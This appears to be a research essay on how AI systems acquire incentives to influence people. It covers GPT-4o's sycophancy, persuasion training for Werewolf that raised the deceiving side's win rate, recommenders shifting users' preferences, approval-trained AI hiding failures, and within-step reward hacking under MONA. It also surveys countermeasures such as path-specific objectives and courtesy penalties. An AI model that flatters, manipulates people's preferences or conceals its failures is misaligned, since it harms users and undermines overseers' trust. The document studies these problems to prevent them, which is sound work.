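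Users' reactions also affected the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead because of the users' response. A company that chooses between versions by how much live users like them selects for pleasing those users, even if every version was trained on a frozen reward.

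OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would penalise flattery that people come to regret. But rewarding long-term satisfaction also gives the model time to change what satisfies them.

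### Planning ahead with a simulated user

A model can also be trained to consider how the user will respond over several turns. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) does this because models that maximise the reward for their next answer tend to guess what a user means instead of asking. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. Guessing is right half the time, so it is worth 0.5. Asking is worth nothing immediately, but it leads to the right answer one turn later, which is worth 0.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the extra reading. A model rewarded only for its next message will guess, even though asking is worth more over both turns.

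CollabLLM instead scores each message $m_j$ by the expected quality of the whole conversation:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\text{history},\ m_j,\ \text{future turns} \mid g)\big]$$

where $g$ is the user's goal. To estimate this, the training system continues the conversation for a few turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reward $R^*$ adds a score for completing the task to another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length.

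This makes the language model a leader that accounts for the user's response when it plans, like Sadigh's car. But most of its reward is closer to the table-clearing robot's, because it increases when the user gets what she came for. The system sets her goal and the reference solution before the conversation starts, so the model cannot improve its task score by changing what she wants. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the reward was the user's approval, which the model could change.

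The engagement rating is less safe because it does not depend on her goal. A model could raise it by drawing her into discussion she does not need, although the length penalty discourages this.

With simulated users, Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the better of two untrained baselines. The absolute gains were modest. Accuracy on difficult maths problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant complained that the original model agreed with nearly everything, and a CollabLLM user complained that it asked for information it already had.

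### When the simulated user is unlike a real one

A leader with the wrong model of its follower can end up worse off by leading, as the corridor robot did. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much this matters for language models. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real users had sent to chatbots.

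They then asked 283 people to do a writing task with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator beat the original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator did so 58.1% of the time.

Models that role-play users are too cooperative and predictable. Real users phrase things confusingly, leave out information and get frustrated. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-playing simulator and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one. So the first assistant had partly learned how to score well with one particular simulator.

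CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, but Wu and colleagues did find gains with real people. The two studies used different assistants, rewards and simulator instructions, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

In Suh and colleagues' experiments, the reward came from other language models, which scored how well the assistant had served the user's intent. That intent was fixed in advance, so a more realistic simulator led to a more useful assistant. If the reward had been the user's approval, that realism could have made the assistant better at manipulating the user.

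Neither kind of simulator learns about the assistant from one conversation to the next. The fine-tuned simulator learned from conversations people had with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and people may respond differently to a new assistant. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant's behaviour.

Kirk and colleagues compared simulated and real users by having GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real participants did, but they predicted individual judgements poorly, talked about different topics, and produced different feedback dynamics. A developer who checks for manipulation only with simulated users could therefore miss some of the ways a model and a real person affect each other over a conversation.

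### Training a speaker to change the next reply

The simulated user in CollabLLM helps the model find out what someone wants. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) train language models to persuade. They use social deduction games such as Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work against the rest and everyone argues about whom to vote out. The current speaker is the leader, and the next speaker is the follower.

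Before each turn, a language model lists three replies that would help the speaker and three that would hurt. A smaller model then rewrites the speaker's planned statement. Its reward for a rewritten statement $u$ is

$$R(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log P(\text{helpful reply}_k \mid u) - \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log P(\text{harmful reply}_k \mid u)$$

where a frozen language model, standing in for the next player, supplies the probabilities.

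The statement affects this reward only through the next player's reply, so in the earlier formula the direct effect is zero and only the influence term remains. The reward does not depend on whether the statement is true, which suits a game where lying is allowed.

Adding the trained rewriter to the strongest existing agent in each game raised its win rate:

| Game | Without rewriter | With rewriter |
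|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 38.6% | 44.7% |
| Avalon | 57.4% | 61.3% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | 48.5% | 51.5% |

In Werewolf, the gain was larger for the side that has to deceive, whose win rate rose from 72.8% to 84.2%. Some of the effect may carry over to people. Sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six AI players. The human player gave the best agent an average of 0.54 votes per game without the rewriter and 0.39 with it. The test was small, but the rewriter had trained only on games between AI players, so a model may not need human data to become more persuasive to humans.

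The stand-in for the next player never learns that the speaker's statements were written to persuade. People who knew this might discount the statements, as Sagheb and colleagues' drivers learned to discount the car's manoeuvres. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the same training could be used to manipulate people outside games.

### A Stackelberg game between two models

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, also train a leader and a follower, but both are policies and neither represents a person. The leader answers a prompt. The follower sees the prompt and the answer, then tries to write an answer that people would prefer. A single language model can play both roles, with an instruction to improve the previous answer when it acts as the follower.

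A fixed preference function $p(y \succ y')$ estimates how often people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Leaving out the penalties for drifting from the starting model, the leader's policy $\pi$ and the follower's policy $\omega$ solve

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \succ y')\big]$$

where $y$ is the leader's answer and $y'$ the follower's.

One reason for this design is that preferences can form a cycle when we combine them across people. Suppose there are three possible answers and three groups of raters:

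| Share of raters | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, then B, then C |
| 35% | B, then C, then A |
| 25% | C, then A, then B |

Majorities of raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no set of scores for the three answers can match all three majorities. In the Stackelberg game, the follower replaces A with C, B with A, and C with B. The share of raters who prefer the leader's answer to the follower's is 40% if the leader chooses A, 35% if it chooses B, and 25% if it chooses C, so the leader chooses A.

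The leader does worse here than at the Nash equilibrium, where each policy wins half the time. The usual guarantee for leaders does not apply because the follower sees the leader's actual answer, not just the probability of each answer. The disadvantage is deliberate, since the aim is to train a follower that can improve on any answer it receives.

This can help a user whose taste differs from the majority's. If the three groups are the same size and she likes A best, three independent draws from the Nash policy have a 70% chance of including A. The leader's answer followed by two revisions is certain to include A, because each revision moves one step round the cycle.

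In their main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues gave the follower a learning rate five times the leader's, which fits Zrnic and colleagues' result that the faster side follows. According to the preference model, the follower's answers beat the original model's 80% of the time and the leader's own answers 60.5% of the time. In a larger experiment, the follower did better than the leader on a benchmark that approximates human preferences but worse on one that tests whether a model follows precise instructions, where the follower scored 61.9% and the leader 71.7%.

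The leader plans for the follower's response, but the follower is another policy, not a person. People influence the game only through the preference function, which in the main experiment came from a dataset of 11,826 conversations that people had rated. Both policies can exploit errors in that function, as with any frozen reward model, but neither gains by changing what a person does.

To tell whether a method gives a model an incentive to influence people, an auditor has to check whose response determines the reward and whether the model's answer can change that response. The word "Stackelberg" in the method's name does not show this. Zhang and colleagues use the word for a speaker whose reward depends entirely on the listener's response, while Wu and colleagues do not use it, although their CollabLLM plans through the user's replies.

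Who leads can also change as a method develops, even if its name stays the same. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could adapt to individual users in real time. If developers trained the two policies on a user's live reactions to each revision, the policies would gain an incentive to influence her.

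## Ways to remove the influence incentive, and what they cost

Designers can change whether an AI gains by influencing people. Chasnov and colleagues, whose machine learned to steer people to its own optimum, conclude that algorithms may need limits when a machine's goals conflict with people's. A designer could make the AI plan as if the human's response were fixed, or not count gains that come through its effect on a chosen variable. Other designs leave the incentive in place and try to make it harmless by penalising the AI when its influence hurts someone or by giving it the human's own reward.

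### Planning as if the response were fixed

The simplest change is to delete the influence term, so that the AI plans around a fixed prediction of what the human will do, as the "predict then plan" cars did. Its actions still affect her, but it no longer chooses them for that effect. If the AI keeps planning this way while she adjusts, play in the quadratic game settles at the Nash equilibrium. Her cost there is 0.144, up from 0.108 when the AI leads, and the AI's is 0.020, up from 0.016.

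She loses here only because the machine's influence happened to benefit her. Deleting the term also removes harmful influence, so the same change helps her in the version of the game that adds $\tfrac{1}{2}m$ to her cost.

The loss is greatest for actions that are useful only because people respond to them, such as using a car's indicator or giving a warning. A planner that holds people's behaviour fixed gives these actions no value, so the designer would have to require them by separate rules.

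Deleting the term from one part of a planner may not be enough. In Fisac and colleagues' highway car, the stored values still favoured making the driver move over. A language model trained by trial and error has no explicit term to delete, so the designer instead has to control which rewards can reinforce which actions.

*MONA* (2025) does this for tasks with several steps. It trains the AI on each step separately, with the reward

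$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards do not reinforce earlier actions. An answer that makes a user easier to please next week therefore earns nothing extra for that, unless the overseer approves of it now. The AI can still act with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer, so training will not reward a good plan that the overseer fails to recognise.

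The AI also keeps an incentive to influence its immediate score, for example by taking actions that look good to the overseer but aren't. *MONA* presents this as a trade-off in which designers accept more reward hacking within single steps, which is easier to address, to get less of it across many steps.

Without the overseer's approval, a short horizon can even encourage harmful influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which earns a click today but loses the user's trust later. A recommender that plans one step ahead always shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

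### Excluding gains through a chosen variable

A designer may want to protect a person's political beliefs from an AI while still letting it plan around her movements. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. The paper's proposed objective gives the AI no credit for gains that come from its effect on the delicate part. In the causal diagrams used for the path test, this objective removes every path from the AI's action to the delicate variable.

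Let $U$ be the AI's total reward, $a$ its action and $Z_a$ the delicate state that would follow from $a$. An ordinary AI maximises the expected value of $U(a, Z_a)$. A path-specific AI maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action chosen by the designer. The delicate state in this formula does not depend on $a$, so the AI cannot gain by changing it.

In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a man is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and collects 10. If the designer treats the man's position as delicate and fixes it at "on the path", the short path is worth nothing in the agent's calculation, so the agent takes the long one. If the man falls in by accident, the agent will use the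 short path at its next decision. A simple penalty for pushing would also work here, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Their method is for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

The designer also has to supply the baseline, $Z_{\bar a}$. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the designer simulate a trusted default policy, apply a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or freeze that state at its current value. They count training on a frozen model of a user's preferences as an example of freezing.

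The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of leader. Suppose the human's number $h$ is the delicate variable in the quadratic game. The designer picks a default machine action $\bar m$, and the machine plans for the response that $\bar m$ would have produced. It copies that number, and the human then responds to what the machine actually does:

| Default $\bar m$ | Response planned for | Machine's choice $m$ | Actual response $h$ | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
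|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| 0 | −0.133 | −0.133 | −0.178 | 0.123 | 0.017 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.064 | 0.025 |

The machine has no influence incentive in any row. But when the default is 0.7, her ideal value for $m$, her cost is lower than the 0.080 she would have as leader, so whoever sets the default has much of a leader's power.

In the last row, the machine plans for 0.1 but she plays −0.1. A car with that kind of error in its plan could hit someone, so it would still need an accurate forecast for its collision checks.

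Estimating the baseline is also hard. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. The designer needs a simulator or further assumptions about how the world works.

Even a correct baseline removes only the incentive to influence people, and an AI can still influence them without that incentive. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on simulated recommenders whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since building loyalty through good service seemed acceptable. The objective slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because users kept seeing the same topics. The method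 makes an AI safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues object to judging an AI by the preferences a person would have had without it. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Without the AI, he would never pursue poetry and would keep the ambition. An AI that serves that ambition will push him into poetry, and he will be miserable.

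Farquhar and colleagues would say this AI has no incentive to control Derek's preferences, because it gains nothing when they change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues would say it has one, because they find an incentive whenever every optimal policy changes a person's preferences compared with doing nothing. Derek is equally unhappy whichever definition is used, so a designer who cares about him has to look at the AI's effects as well as its incentives.

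### Penalising harmful influence

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, keep the car as leader but make it count the inconvenience it causes. Its cost becomes

$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

where $C_{\text{self}}$ covers the car's own aims, $C_H$ is the human driver's cost once she has responded to the car's plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the best she could have done in some alternative situation. The car pays for making her worse off than in the alternative, but earns nothing for making her better off.

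In simulation, raising $\lambda$ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged in front of the human driver, so she braked less. When she was driving slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind her instead. At an intersection, a selfish car turned left across her path and made her brake, while a courteous one waited for her to pass.

The courtesy term also helped to describe how people drive. Sun and colleagues fitted cost functions with and without it to 100 real lane changes on a Californian highway. When tested on another 53, the version with the term produced paths closer to the real ones. Sun and colleagues still consider $\lambda$ difficult to set, because a cost function that describes human drivers well may not be the one a car should optimise.

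The penalty depends on which alternative the car's behavior is compared with. Sun and colleagues consider a world without the car, a car that does everything it can to help the driver, and a car that carries on as before. Suppose the driver wants to turn right into the path of the approaching car. If the alternative is that the car carries on, she would have had to slow down anyway, so even a courteous car goes first. With either of the other alternatives, the courteous car slows down and lets her go.

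*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses the speed limit as the baseline and penalises the squared difference between it and the human driver's speed, so a driver who prefers to go slower than the limit always counts as inconvenienced.

Unlike deleting the influence term, a courtesy penalty can separate helpful from harmful influence. Suppose the penalty in the quadratic game uses the human's Nash cost as the alternative. In the original version, a leading machine lowers the human's cost, so the penalty is zero and both players keep the benefit. In the version that adds $\tfrac{1}{2}m$ to her cost, raising $m$ from $-0.2$ increases her cost at a rate of 0.18 and lowers the machine's at a rate of 0.067. Any penalty weight $\lambda$ above about 0.37 therefore keeps the machine at $-0.2$.

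But she responds the same way in both versions. A prediction of what she will do is therefore enough for a car that holds her response fixed, but not for a courteous car, which needs a model of what she cares about.

A courteous car may also influence people more. In one simulation, the car had to use a human driver's lane to pass an obstacle, with a third car behind it. With enough weight on courtesy, it backed up to block the third car until the human driver had passed. The car was courteous only to that driver, so the third driver had to wait.

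Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, apply a similar idea to what people want. They measure engagement, $\hat r_t(u)$, by how well the item a user chooses at time $t$ matches preferences $u$. A recommender that plans over many steps can raise engagement by shifting her preferences towards something easier to satisfy. Theirs instead maximises

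$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\big[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\big]$$

where $u_t$ is her current preferences, $u_0$ is her initial preferences and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is what she would have come to prefer if she had seen random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the two baselines count. In the tests, all three parts counted equally.

| Recommender | Match with current preferences | With initial preferences | With preferences under random recommendations |
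|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead for engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans one step for engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty cut engagement by about 30% for the recommender that plans ahead, and raised the sum of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05. The higher sum is weak evidence of success, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. Better evidence is that the simulated users' preferences stayed closer to both baselines. The ranking also held when the recommender trained on a model of users learned from their past choices, which is all a real company would have.

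All of the users were simulated, in an environment designed to reward manipulation. The baselines are also debatable. Few people would consider the tastes they would develop from a random feed to be their natural ones, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues present this baseline only as an approximation. They accept that the method will penalise some harmless changes, such as when good recommendations lead someone to discover a love of opera.

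### Giving the AI the human's reward

If the machine in the quadratic game had the human's cost function, it would choose $m = 0.7$. The human would respond with $h = 0.1$ and reach her ideal outcome, and the machine's influence term would be zero. This assumes that she knows everything relevant and responds perfectly.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024), the human and the assistant share a reward, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but neither can observe everything. The assistant interferes with the human's observations if it takes an action that leaves her with less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

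Having the assistant share the human's reward often makes it more open. Suppose it tries to install some software, which works half the time, and she then decides whether to run an experiment. If she runs it, she earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. If she can't tell whether the installation worked, she should not run the experiment, and gets 0. If the assistant turns on error logging, she runs it only when the installation worked, for an average of 0.5. The assistant that best serves her reward therefore reveals its failures, whereas an AI trained for approval may hide them.

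Emmons and colleagues found three reasons why even an ideal assistant might interfere:

- **It knows something she does not.** She asks for a list of the available versions of a program. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software but has no way to tell her, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list.
- **It wants to learn her preferences.** She has to choose between two similar computers, and the assistant needs to know whether she would prefer a very different kind. It makes one of them look like that kind and watches what she picks.
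- **She makes mistakes.** A short summary may lead her to a better decision than a full manual.

The manual leaves her worse off than the summary because, in the model, she makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She is choosing between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. From the summary she learns which is better, and from the manual she also learns by how much. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, so she picks it 98% of the time and earns 3.93. With the manual, she picks it 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and her average falls to 3.86.

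The shortened list of versions may leave her no less informed overall. If she knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, the shortened list shows her which ones will work, which the full list would not. Emmons and colleagues prove that if she takes the assistant's whole policy into account, at least one optimal pair of policies always avoids interference. They also prove that open communication in both directions removes the need to interfere for the first two reasons, but caution that real messages take time and can be misunderstood.

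In simulations, the assistant could hide some of five products before the human chose one. The human and the assistant each knew things about the products that the other did not. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products and so making the choice for her. When she chose well, hiding too many wasted what she knew. The more the assistant knew that she did not, the more it gained by hiding products. The human was simulated too, and the results depend on the assistant having the right model of her mistakes, because an assistant that underestimated her would take away choices she could have made well.

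A shared reward faces a deeper problem if the AI can change the reward itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues write the human's reward as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for her preferences, beliefs and mood, and let the AI's actions change $\theta$. An AI that maximises how satisfied a person is at each moment then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ the AI's action. In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each further one +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracies pays off from the third step onwards.

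The AI's behaviour depends on which of Bob's possible rewards it serves:

| Reward that the AI serves | What it does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist if it has more than two steps |
| Bob's at the end | Turns him into one even if it has only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already was one |
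| Every one Bob could come to have | Does nothing |

The last row is a proposal by Carroll, Foote and colleagues to allow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward the person could come to have. This rules out manipulating Bob, but it would also rule out a lot of help. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

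The mathematics does not determine which is right. If the AI instead persuaded a man who hates exercise to take up running, and he came to love it, the numbers could be identical to Bob's, but many people would want the AI to persuade him. Carroll, Foote and colleagues likewise note that whether their own example seems acceptable depends on the story attached to it.

### Which influence to keep

People often use an AI because they want it to influence them. Advice is useless if it cannot change what anyone does, and a tutor or therapist fails if the people they work with don't change. Self-driving cars that never relied on other drivers to make room would bring back the frozen robot problem.

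Influence can also help an AI find out what someone wants. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) studies this use of influence and tests it with hide-and-seek, in which a robot seeker has to work out which route the hider is following. One of the researchers controlled the hider in the real-world trials, so these trials offer little evidence about how other people would react. Revealing her plan puts the hider at a disadvantage, so the influence that helps a robot understand a partner can also be used against an opponent.

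*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, and that designers should govern it instead of aiming for neutrality. Some influence is indeed unavoidable, as the drift under random recommendations showed. But that is not a reason to reward an AI for influencing people, because an AI that changes people by accident will not search for the changes that would increase its reward most.

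The case for removing the incentive is stronger when the designer does not know what is good for the person, or has reasons to want something else. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalised models but warns that they could gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. The users would sincerely report being satisfied, so measuring satisfaction would not reveal the problem.

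Some evidence suggests that the incentives built into a task affect how current models behave. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on six tasks. Their manipulation varied with the incentive in bargaining and committee tasks, where the incentive was part of the task's structure. In an inbox-sorting task, merely stating an incentive in the prompt had little effect, as the researchers had predicted. The experiments did not retrain the models, but they suggest that designers should change what a task rewards rather than rely on changing its description.

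A designer can also treat different kinds of influence differently. A merging car could count on a driver to ease off slightly, be penalized if she has to brake hard, and keep enough room to stop if she does neither. An AI tutor needs to change what a student knows, but it doesn't need to be rewarded for making her easier to please. Its designer could base its reward on her results on a test that someone else sets, rather than on her ratings of the tutor.
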